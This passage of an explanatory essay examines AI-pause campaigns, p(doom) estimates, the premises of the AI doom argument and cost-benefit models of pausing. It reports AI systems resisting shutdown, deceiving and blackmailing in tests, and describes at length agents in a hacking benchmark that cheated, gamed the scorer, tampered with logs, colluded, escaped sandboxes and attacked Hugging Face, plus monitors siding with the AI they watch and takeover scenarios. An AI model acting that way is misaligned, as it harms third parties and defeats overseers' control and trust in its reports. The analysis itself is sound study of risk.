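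One larger reason for caution is that nine out of ten people did not respond, and those who did may have been more or less worried than the rest. AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could automate every occupation, they put the 50 percent date at 2098. The general question on extinction also has no deadline, so nobody can convert its 10 percent into a yearly risk, as Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out.

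The respondents also have no data on past extinctions by AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes such figures as experts' "best guesses" in the absence of empirical evidence. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. The typical answer is a moderate risk, so a campaigner who cites the survey is not arguing from near-certain doom, even if they believe in it.

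### Private belief and public wording

The 14 percent figure Meindertsma uses is about a third of his own estimate. An obvious reason to use the lower number is that strangers will trust AI researchers more than the founder of a protest group.

Elmore doubts that such numbers persuade people. She told WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026) that AI companies had made "deliberate use of p doom" in a way that "makes people inured". She said the public finds it absurd that anyone would sell a product with a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, and so concludes that the seller is boasting. In her account, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei first needed to talk about extinction because the people they wanted to hire cared about it. If she is right, a campaigner who leads with a high p(doom) risks sounding like someone promoting an AI company's products.

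Fear of ridicule is an older reason for restraint. When Elmore was becoming convinced of the danger, she asked people working on alignment why they didn't tell the public. She told Shapira they had answered that the idea was "just so weird" that people would dismiss it and the community would look bad.

Fournes argues that a movement needs one clear, simple demand, but he is happy to let policy organisations find "more palatable ways" of presenting it to lawmakers, as long as their worldview is similar enough. A lobbying group's softer language may therefore reflect its audience more than its beliefs. Campaigners can also have reasons to sound more alarmed. Fournes has written that getting more people "to freak out as fast as possible" is the best chance of lowering the odds of extinction.

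The layout of PauseAI's list of p(doom) estimates has become more alarming. In October 2024 the list ran from lowest to highest, starting with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks doom is less likely than an asteroid strike. By May 2026 PauseAI had reversed the order, putting Roman Yampolskiy at the top, and had added other dangers for comparison. Ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette are just below Yudkowsky's estimate, and a gunshot wound to the chest is a little below Meindertsma's. Yet PauseAI doesn't ask readers to be nearly certain of doom before they join. It ends the page by telling them that "however high your p(doom) is", they probably agree that AI companies should not gamble with our future.

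The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak quoted three marchers at a PauseAI UK protest in London in 2026, and they weren't certain of extinction either. Chris said that AI "could potentially extinguish human life". Josh said that an AI smarter than all humans "could pose a risk" to everyone on the planet. Alastair thought humans were likely to lose control of AI but described extinction as the worst case. Three people are too few to represent a march of hundreds, and others in the movement may be closer to Yudkowsky's view. Elmore told Shapira that she still hears every day of people who come to PauseAI because they read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

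## What did they keep of the technical case, and what did they simplify?

PauseAI kept most of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument. ControlAI's public explainer has little of it beyond the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence, and StopAI replaced much of it with a demand for proof of safety. These simplifications make the case easier to accept, but some leave out the step from a powerful AI to human extinction.

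### The argument and its critics

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem*, a free essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, makes much the same case. Both depend on six premises:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Intelligence doesn't give an AI good goals.
3. Most goals give an AI a reason to gain power and resist shutdown.
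4. Training doesn't reliably give an AI the goal that its developers intend.
5. Safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones.
6. Nobody can undo the first critical failure.

MIRI expects AI to pass human level quickly because it has often done so in narrower fields. AlphaGo Zero, an AI that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and was far better than any human three days later. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and connecting ten times as many chips is easier than evolving a bigger skull. An AI that could do AI research might also speed up its own improvement.

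A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt how much a superintelligence could do. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, grants that an AI could greatly speed up science but thinks that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might still be hard. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would get more out of existing data than we do and would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Their argument requires only that it be powerful enough to defeat us.

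MIRI argues that an AI can give the right answers on an ethics test without sharing the values behind them, so a very intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily be wise or kind, though many people assume it would. Stockfish, the leading chess program, plays extremely well but never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness. *No, no, no. What if we’re not doomed that way?* (2019), a post on the blog Human Iterations, disputes the idea that greater intelligence brings only danger and no wisdom. If the post is right, an AI clever enough to outwit us might also give up a pointless aim. But con artists often understand their victims very well, so understanding what people value clearly doesn't always lead to caring about it.

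The third premise explains why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might be dangerous. Suppose its goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person in the way is an obstacle, like a wall. So is anyone who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal, because then the ball might never reach the top. The AI would have this reason to resist even if it didn't fear death. Money, computers and influence would help with almost any goal, so MIRI expects a conflict with humans over resources. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction Risk* (2024) compares humans to crabgrass on the site of a planned parking lot.

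When Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues published *The Compendium* in 2024, one reader objected that modern AI systems behave much more like people and don't doggedly pursue one objective. MIRI answers this kind of objection by saying that chatbots seem aimless for the same reason they are bad at long projects. AI companies want systems that can finish long projects, which takes persistence when things go wrong.

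The same reader pointed out that generals in many countries could attempt a coup but don't, although nobody can read or edit their minds. Another reader replied that a coup needs many people to cooperate, and some of them would report the plot. Copies of a single AI might cooperate more easily. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, also thinks people have comparatively neglected the gap between AI gaining power and humans losing it.

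Yudkowsky and Soares support the fourth premise by comparing AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, but it left us with a taste for sugar and fat, which now leads us to eat junk food. In the same way, they think, training an AI to be helpful may leave it with some other goal that only happened to produce helpful behaviour during training. Engineers can't check for this by reading the system's code, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training.

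MIRI is more worried about inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into an AI at all, than about outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal. Bostrom's paperclip story describes a failure of outer alignment, in which the owners chose the goal badly. MIRI thinks developers who asked for paperclips might not even get an AI with the goal of making them.

Kraus thinks the comparison with evolution is weak, because no engineer was there to pause it, test the results and make changes. Selective breeding may be a better comparison, since breeders choose the traits they want and have produced many friendly dogs, but they start with an animal whose basic character they already know. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* goes further, arguing that human values form by principles not very different from those behind current AI training, so developers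 might be able to guide a similar process in a machine. Whether training can instill the intended values is probably the most important point of disagreement, because an AI that really wanted what its makers intended would have much less reason to fight them.

Even if current methods work on current systems, they might fail once an AI can overpower us. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could beat him up, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI that can't yet overpower us is in the same position as Bob in the town. Developers could try to trick it into thinking it had real power, but if the trick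 worked, they would only have tested an AI that was easy to fool.

Kraus replies that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why there should be a sharp divide between AI that people can study safely and AI that could kill everyone. If capabilities grow gradually, each generation of AI could help make the next one safer. The supplement partly answers this by pointing out that an AI will at some point have its first real chance to take over, even if its abilities grew slowly until then. No one yet knows how much its behaviour would change at that point.

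As for the last premise, engineers often fail the first time they do something new. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that lost contact with Earth after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a leaking valve that nobody could reach to repair. NASA could build other probes, but nobody could try again if a superintelligence killed everyone.

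Kraus objects that a misaligned AI might try to take over and fail, because companies could guard their systems against theft, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read a stronger system's messages for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares think we would lose anyway, like cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army, and that the AI monitors might side with the AI they were watching. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* granted that an AI expecting stronger rivals to appear later might attempt a takeover with only a 10 percent chance of success, but thought we would probably survive the attempt and learn from it.

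MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. If the first premise means that somebody does build superintelligence, and each of the six premises is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. To reach 90 percent overall, each would have to be about 98 percent likely. Someone who gave two of them even odds would get 25 percent or less. The calculation is crude, since AI might kill everyone by some other route, but it shows how a person can find each step of the argument plausible and still put the chance of doom well below 90 percent.

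### Which premises the campaigners kept

The table compares the book with the summary of *The Compendium*, PauseAI's and ControlAI's pages explaining extinction risk, and StopAI's press releases and interviews. A premise missing from these sources may appear in a group's other writing.

| Premise | The book | *The Compendium* | PauseAI | ControlAI | StopAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build superintelligence | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Replaces with expert forecasts | Keeps |
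| Intelligence doesn't give an AI good goals | Keeps | Keeps, as "indifferent to our fate" | Keeps | Drops | Replaces with lack of proof that its goals are safe |
| Most goals reward power and resisting shutdown | Keeps | Replaces with our powerlessness | Keeps | Replaces with test incidents | Only hints at it |
| Training may not instil the intended goal | Keeps | Says only that the problem is unsolved | Keeps | Keeps in one sentence | Replaces with lack of proof |
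| Methods may fail on stronger systems | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Replaces with danger that grows with capability | Replaces with "safe forever" |
| Nobody can undo the first critical failure | Keeps | Drops | Keeps in an essay by its founder | Replaces with permanent loss of control | Implies it |

PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* is the campaigners' fullest explanation. It defines intelligence as how good something is at achieving its goals, which leaves open what those goals are. It then lists three things an AI would seek whatever its final goals were: more resources, its own survival, and protection from changes to its goals. It also warns that an AI that knew people could switch it off might behave well until it was sure of winning, which is the same problem as Bob's.

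The page doesn't discuss the need to succeed on the first attempt, but Meindertsma had made that point in an essay with Otto Barten, director of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. They wrote that people solve hard problems by trial and error, and that the first trial of an uncontrolled superintelligence could be a disaster. They also compared a conflict with superintelligence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where we can't predict his moves but know that we will lose. One commenter objected that humans would start such a conflict with most of the pieces. He said that he could easily beat Stockfish if it started without its queen, and that an angry bear could beat him in a cage despite his PhD. Another commenter replied that the AI would also have advantages, because it would think much faster and would have read almost everything.

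PauseAI adds an argument from evolution that isn't among the six premises. It argues that people keep making and trying new versions of AI, so eventually one will try to preserve itself, and "a single rogue AI is all it takes." This resembles the argument that Remmelt Ellen made for StopAI, though Ellen was thinking of a much slower process. PauseAI's conclusion doesn't follow, because a rogue AI would also have to defeat people and every other AI, including equally capable ones still on our side.

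PauseAI also considers what would happen if someone solved alignment. Whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could overthrow governments, so PauseAI wants such a system to be democratically controlled as well as provably safe. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) similarly thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, and that many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. PauseAI can therefore make a case to someone who rejects the fourth premise, though that case is as much about misuse and tyranny as about extinction.

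*The Compendium* focuses more on AI's power than on its goals. Leahy and his co-authors argue that once AI can do anything a person can do at a computer, it will also do AI research and become so capable that it is like a god compared with us. They argue that it would then reshape the world while we were powerless to stop it, much as humans have driven other species to extinction without hating them.

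One reader told the authors that people without a technical background expect an AGI to be cooperative and ethical, and need to hear early on why it would kill anyone. He suggested admitting that the idea sounds crazy and promising an explanation. One author answered that this hedging would make them sound more uncertain and defensive than they wanted. The reader was asking for more about the second premise, which the summary covers in only a few words. Without that premise, the comparison with animals is weak, because humans have also spent a lot of money protecting pandas.

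### Experts in place of reasons

PauseAI and ControlAI both begin with what experts think. PauseAI leads with the 14 percent survey figure and then quotes Stephen Hawking, Hinton, Altman and others. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* gives the one-sentence 2023 statement, with photographs of its best-known signatories, before explaining anything about how AI works. MIRI also quotes this statement in the introduction to *The Problem*.

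Most people can't assess a claim about inner alignment, so it is reasonable for them to ask what AI researchers think. Citing those researchers is also effective. An online panic began in September 2026 when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss a 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe. They had learned that the people building the technology were frightened of it, without learning about instrumental goals.

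Experts disagree about the risk, and some have given inconsistent estimates, so a campaigner can choose which number to cite. MIRI, for example, quotes Hinton giving a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and also quotes him in April 2024 putting the existential threat at more than 50 percent.

ControlAI also reads more into the 2023 statement than it contains. Its *Extinction from AI* says that experts "really do mean" that everyone on Earth could die. Some signatories certainly do, but the statement doesn't say how extinction would happen or that superintelligence would cause it, so signing it doesn't show that someone accepts ControlAI's account of the danger.

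An undated PauseAI flyer is more careful. It says there is no complete consensus, names Yann LeCun as a dissenter, and argues that ignoring such a warning from AI experts would be "stunningly reckless." This argument doesn't depend on any of the six premises. But a reader who accepts it can't tell whether new research makes the danger larger or smaller without asking the experts again.

### "No one can control it"

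ControlAI explains that engineers grow AI systems, "more like an organism", rather than programming them like ordinary software. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same image. ControlAI reduces the fourth premise to one sentence, saying that there is no reliable way to set an AI's goals precisely. It then argues that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will hand control to the AI, "since no one can control superintelligent AIs".

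"Control" here can mean either choosing what an AI wants or being able to stop it. Parents can't choose what their adult children want and usually can't stop them either, but the children seldom kill their parents. To get from a lack of control to extinction, the campaigners need to explain why the AI would do something that kills us, and that takes the second and third premises. ControlAI's explainer has no general argument for either, only examples of AI systems behaving badly in tests.

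The simpler version still has advantages. A legislator doesn't have to decide whether machines have goals to accept that nobody should build something they can't control. This version is also harder to refute, because current AI systems plainly do things their developers didn't intend.

ControlAI has been open about the risk of extinction. When a critic accused its leaders of "strategic conflation" of extinction risk, Miotti pointed to years of speeches, articles and testimony in which he and Leahy had named extinction explicitly. The explainer also mentions extinction in its title. However, ControlAI has simplified the account of how extinction would come about.

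PauseAI sometimes goes further than ControlAI. It writes in the summary of one page that nobody understands how AI models work, nobody can predict their behaviour "and nobody will be able to control them". The first two claims are exaggerations, because researchers understand parts of these models and can predict some of what they do. The third is a prediction, and it doesn't fit PauseAI's demand for a pause, because the pause could never end if the prediction is right.

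StopAI avoids this inconsistency by demanding proof that an AI will stay safe forever. With that standard, it also doesn't have to show that training instils the wrong goals, but no evidence could meet the standard for AI or anything else.

### Incidents in place of theory

ControlAI writes that in tests, AI systems "already lie, blackmail, and even attempt to kill" to avoid shutdown. PauseAI links to cases of AI seeking power and preserving itself. It also describes ChaosGPT, an early agent whose user told it to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapon, identified a Soviet nuclear bomb and tweeted about it.

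Yudkowsky and Soares use incidents too, including a hacking test of OpenAI's model o1, as the reviewer cipher notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*. Citing such tests is good practice in principle, since the theory predicts that more capable AI will resist interference and tests can show whether it does. But the experimenters often build the conflict into the test. *The Compendium* mentioned reports that o1 had been deceptive, and a reader complained that the testers had induced the deception while measuring what the model could do. The authors promised to reread the research and said they would probably change the wording.

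The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a stronger case, because nobody asked the AI to attack a real company. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and put each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. OpenAI reports that in May, agents used Artifactory, a program for storing software, to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July they compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, according to CyberScoop. The agents then used another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get out of their sandboxes, planted a malicious dataset that ran code on Hugging Face's machines, and stole cloud credentials.

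Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported. The agents were trying to beat the test, ExploitGym. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they found a way to cheat on all of it within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs.

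The attack drew many new volunteers to PauseAI. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one we get.

The attack is good evidence for the third premise. The agents had a harmless goal, passing a test, and in pursuing it they broke into another company's computers and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The attack also weakens the hope that many separate AI systems would fail to cooperate against human wishes, since hundreds of them cooperated here. But readers discussing the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong singled out an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

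The attack is weaker evidence for the fourth premise. According to CyberScoop, the model that did most of the attacking was an internal one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it showed both traits in the attack. OpenAI may have got the traits it trained for in a place where it didn't want them, or training may have instilled a desire to score well by any means. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour like this comes from particular training runs. The answer matters because a fault in one training run might be fixable, while a fault in the whole method might not be.

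The attack shows very little about the last two premises. These agents couldn't overpower humanity, so their behaviour can't show what an AI would do if it could. People also survived the failure and could learn from it. Kraus writes that visible disruptions could easily occur before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that public alarm could lead governments to act. But the agents' earlier use of Artifactory was a warning of sorts, and it didn't prevent the attack. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think humanity responds badly to shocks, could fairly point to that.

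How much the attack should raise someone's estimate of doom depends on how likely the attack would have been if the doom argument were wrong. Someone might start at 20 percent and think such an attack was 90 percent likely if superintelligence would kill us, and 60 percent likely if AI is merely troublesome (all three numbers are invented). Their estimate should then rise to about 27 percent. It would rise much further if they thought only the doom argument could explain the attack, but careless testing and an overly persistent model could also explain it.

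### Which version persuades people?

Campaigners on both sides of this question tend to think that the message they sincerely believe is also good publicity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people who favour gradual measures think a moderate tone keeps academics, companies and governments listening. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might act if someone made the case plainly.

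ControlAI has the most practical method. Miotti says the group improves its arguments and pitch every week using feedback from its meetings with lawmakers. This probably removes whatever confuses or annoys them, which may be why its explainer has so little about goals. But the meetings can't show how much a given argument persuades. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be worried, and all of them have been reading news about AI over the same months. To measure the effect of the pitch apart from the news, ControlAI would have to give different versions to randomly chosen groups and compare how many people in each changed their minds.

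## Does the case for a pause or a ban need near-certain doom?

A pause can be justified even if extinction is fairly unlikely. It depends on how large the risk is, how much of it a pause would remove, and what people would give up in the meantime. Critics of a pause mostly argue about the last two. A permanent ban is harder to justify at a moderate risk, at least for someone who cares only about people alive today and expects a safe superintelligence to give them much longer lives.

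### When a pause is worth its cost

A critic on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, claimed that PauseAI's premise "only makes sense if you have extremely high AI extinction probabilities". Another user asked for a justification in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*. A short calculation shows when the critic would be right.

Let p be the chance of extinction without a pause, r the share of that risk a pause would remove, V the value that extinction would destroy, and C the cost of pausing. A pause is worth it if

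p × r × V > C

Suppose a pause removes a fifth of the risk but reduces V by 1 percent (all numbers in this example are invented). The pause is worthwhile if p is above 5 percent, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The benefit is 19 times the loss at p = 95 percent and twice the loss at p = 10 percent. Someone who is nearly certain of doom therefore finds the decision much easier, but someone at 10 percent reaches the same one.

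The 5 percent threshold depends on the other numbers. If a pause removed only 2 percent of the risk, p would have to be above 50 percent. If it removed less than 1 percent, it wouldn't be justified even if doom were certain, so the critic is right about a pause that does very little. If a pause made extinction more likely, r would be negative, and a high p(doom) would be a reason to oppose one.

*You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* puts the chance of AI dooming humanity in the next 15 years at 2.76 percent. If a pause sacrificed 1 percent of the value that doom would destroy, it would have to remove more than 36 percent of that risk to be worthwhile. Someone with this p(doom) can support safety research, which is cheap, and still doubt that a pause is a good idea.

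The loss from a pause depends on whose lives count. Bostrom (2026) says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of humanity. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, and only people alive now count, then waiting about 15 months would lose 1 percent of V. Someone who also counts future generations will put V far higher, since extinction would prevent all of their lives. For that person, the main risk of a delay is that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that were 0.1 percent a year (also invented), waiting about ten years would lose 1 percent of V.

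### The 2023 pause debate

In September 2023, six months after the open letter, the EA Forum held a debate about whether to push for a pause. West (2023) announced it in *Debate series* and invited the first participants. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists contributions from Holly Elmore, Joseph Miller, Remmelt Ellen and Connor Leahy that autumn, so the debate included people from or close to all three campaign groups.

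Elmore called for a global, indefinite pause on frontier AI until it was safe to proceed, and she didn't base this on any particular probability of extinction. She thought a pause would also help with job losses and misinformation, benefits that matter even to someone with a low p(doom). She said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the most basic case for a pause is that "we don't know what we're doing".

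In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, Lukas Gloor defended a pause even if the baseline risk of ruin were "only" 5 percent. Greg Colbourn instead argued from a high p(doom), and the title of his post called a global stop "our only reasonable hope". PauseAI later aimed to appeal to both kinds of supporter by addressing readers with any p(doom).

A commenter replied to Gloor that even at 5 percent he would wait until there was a significant chance of imminent danger. He imagined a big campaign to stop GPT-5 over extinction risk. The campaign fails, nothing terrible happens, and the same thing happens with GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a truly dangerous AI comes along, everyone laughs at the idea of a pause. This could still happen, but after more than three years of unheeded calls for a pause, PauseAI had not become a laughing stock by September 2026, when its sign-ups surged.

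Others wanted to delay the pause. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab proposed "conditional pauses", which would begin only if AI met some agreed standard of danger. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed a "surgical pause", timed for when it would do the most good. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore called it crazy to think anyone could pick the perfect moment. Developers who plan to stop just before AI becomes too dangerous need to know when that will be, and she thought anyone who knew that would already have solved much of the problem. She also wanted to start asking for a pause early because governments are slow.

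### How a pause could backfire

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, partly because alignment research depends on trying things out. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their theories explained very little about how to align one. She expected a pause to bring those conditions back by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. That part of her argument has dated, because researchers who stopped building stronger models in late 2026 could still study agents that had broken into another company's servers.

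Her second reason was a compute overhang, the unused computing power that builds up while training is paused. If companies kept improving chips, and performance for a given price doubled every 2.5 years, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Lifting the pause all at once could cause a sudden jump in capability. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps, because people would have little time to notice and correct mistakes. On her view, r could therefore well be negative.

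Elmore accepted during the debate that an overhang could in principle make a pause too dangerous, but she expected the extra time for research to matter more. Governments could limit chip production, or raise the legal limit on training in small steps. Belrose had already argued that even ending the pause gradually would let computing power for training grow faster than it would have without a pause, and she doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule.

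The third problem is that some countries might not pause. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join labs in those countries, perhaps working remotely. Secret labs could also rent computers abroad. A treaty between all the countries that matter would prevent this, but she thought each would be tempted to cheat, since AGI would be far more useful to an army than chemical weapons. A pause in one country would therefore remove less of the risk than a worldwide pause, and it might remove none if that country had the most careful companies.

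Belrose opposed a worldwide pause too, because she thought the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Enforcement takes more power when training runs are easier to hide. Inspectors can find a huge data centre without watching ordinary people. But chips keep getting cheaper, and if people could one day train a dangerous AI at home, enforcing a ban might mean monitoring everyone's computer. The threat to freedom therefore grows with the length of a pause, which makes it a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a short halt.

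Bostrom adds that a short halt could become permanent, because each time the date to resume arrived, people might decide it was still too soon. He also warns that a government might exempt its armed forces, so that AI development would continue in secret and with more attention to weapons. He prefers a pause in which the leading company voluntarily slows down while it is still ahead, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says that the leader is only a few months ahead and that it isn't clear who the leader is.

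These objections depend heavily on the details of the pause. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, thought a pause would be bad if it came from executive orders that the next president might overturn, with patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms, though he called this a guess he wasn't confident in. Supporters and critics often disagree because they picture different pauses, and critics tend to picture the kind they think real governments would produce.

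### Bostrom's case for risky surgery

Bostrom wrote the book that first worried Meindertsma, but his 2026 paper argues that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease who will die soon without the operation, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette.

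His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

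Building advanced AI would give people a longer expected life than a permanent ban would, as long as the chance of doom is below about 97 percent. If people would gain only 20 extra years, the limit falls to 33 percent. Both figures assume the alternative is a permanent ban, so they are not evidence against a pause.

For that, Bostrom asks how long to wait while research makes AI safer. In the basic version, the best waiting time in years is

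t = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, s is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk today is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes s about 0.105. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 percent. Waiting another year would cut the risk by roughly 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have survived the launch and had a very long life. The gain and the loss are about equal, so waiting longer no longer helps.

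The table shows results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for research that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Each column keeps the changes from the columns to its left. The second column discounts future years of life by 3 percent annually, the third makes life after superintelligence twice as good, and the fourth makes people more reluctant to gamble with the years they already expect.

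| Risk if launched today | Basic model | Discounting | Better life | Caution about gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

In these models, how long a pause is justified depends heavily on p(doom). A moderate risk justifies a short wait or none, while near-certain doom justifies waiting well over a decade. A permanent ban is rarely best. In the basic model, it is best only if the risk is 99 percent and research never makes AI safer. With discounting, a 50 percent risk is enough, but only if research never helps. StopAI's members roughly share that view of research, since they think nobody can ever show that an AGI is safe.

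The models probably make waiting look more harmful than it is. Bostrom assumes that people of every age have a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 0.8 percent. At that rate, the best wait in the 50 percent case would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. Twenty years is too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait is probably still longer than the one in his table.

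A more detailed version assumes that research speeds up once an AGI exists, because people can then study the real system and use it to help them. Progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. The best time to pause is usually once the AGI exists, for between a few months and a few years, and it can even be worth speeding up development to get there sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", whereas PauseAI wants development to stop much earlier.

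His advice depends on AGI being fairly safe to keep in a laboratory, because in his models AI causes a catastrophe only at launch. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at the time. If a system can do serious harm before anyone launches it, a pause just before launch may come too late, which supports Elmore's point about the cliff.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is, but safety tests provide some evidence. The best plan then is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed date. PauseAI also wants the end of a pause to depend on safety conditions, though it would surely want stricter tests than these, which usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

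### Whose lives count

Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, but they may not agree. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, aged 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, and calls support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom allows for such cases, since people can disagree about the danger or care about someone younger.

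A LessWrong commenter complained that the calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* left out almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it to argue for developing AI faster. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but thought that approach could be one part of a more plausible view. He says in the paper that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

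Counting future generations changes the answer. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compared the danger of launching superintelligence with the danger that some other catastrophe happens during the wait. In this model, waiting is best as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing proportionally faster than the other dangers are adding up. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people would accept a higher risk. A few percent is still far below the 97 percent in Bostrom's simplest model.

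Economists have studied a similar choice. In a 2024 paper by Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. If that happens quickly, there is little reason to risk everyone's life for more wealth. But if AI also helps people live longer, Jones finds that a much larger risk becomes acceptable. Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded in 2020 that faster growth might instead make humanity safer in the long run, because richer societies spend more on safety.

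### Arguments that don't need a probability

Some arguments for a pause, such as those about who has the burden of proof, don't weigh costs and benefits. Belrose thinks the burden falls on the people who want a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. Elmore wants companies to prove that their products are safe. She told The Inside View that people in tech assume they may build whatever they like unless someone has a "huge compelling reason" to stop them. She thinks such a reason already exists, but also that governments can stop development first and find out whether it is safe afterwards.

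Both can point to precedents. Drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it, while software companies usually face no such requirement. AI that might kill everyone seems more like a medicine, except that a bad medicine harms only the people who take it. But regulators approve medicines with rare fatal side effects if the benefits are large enough, so even a company that has to prove its product is safe needs to know how safe it must be.

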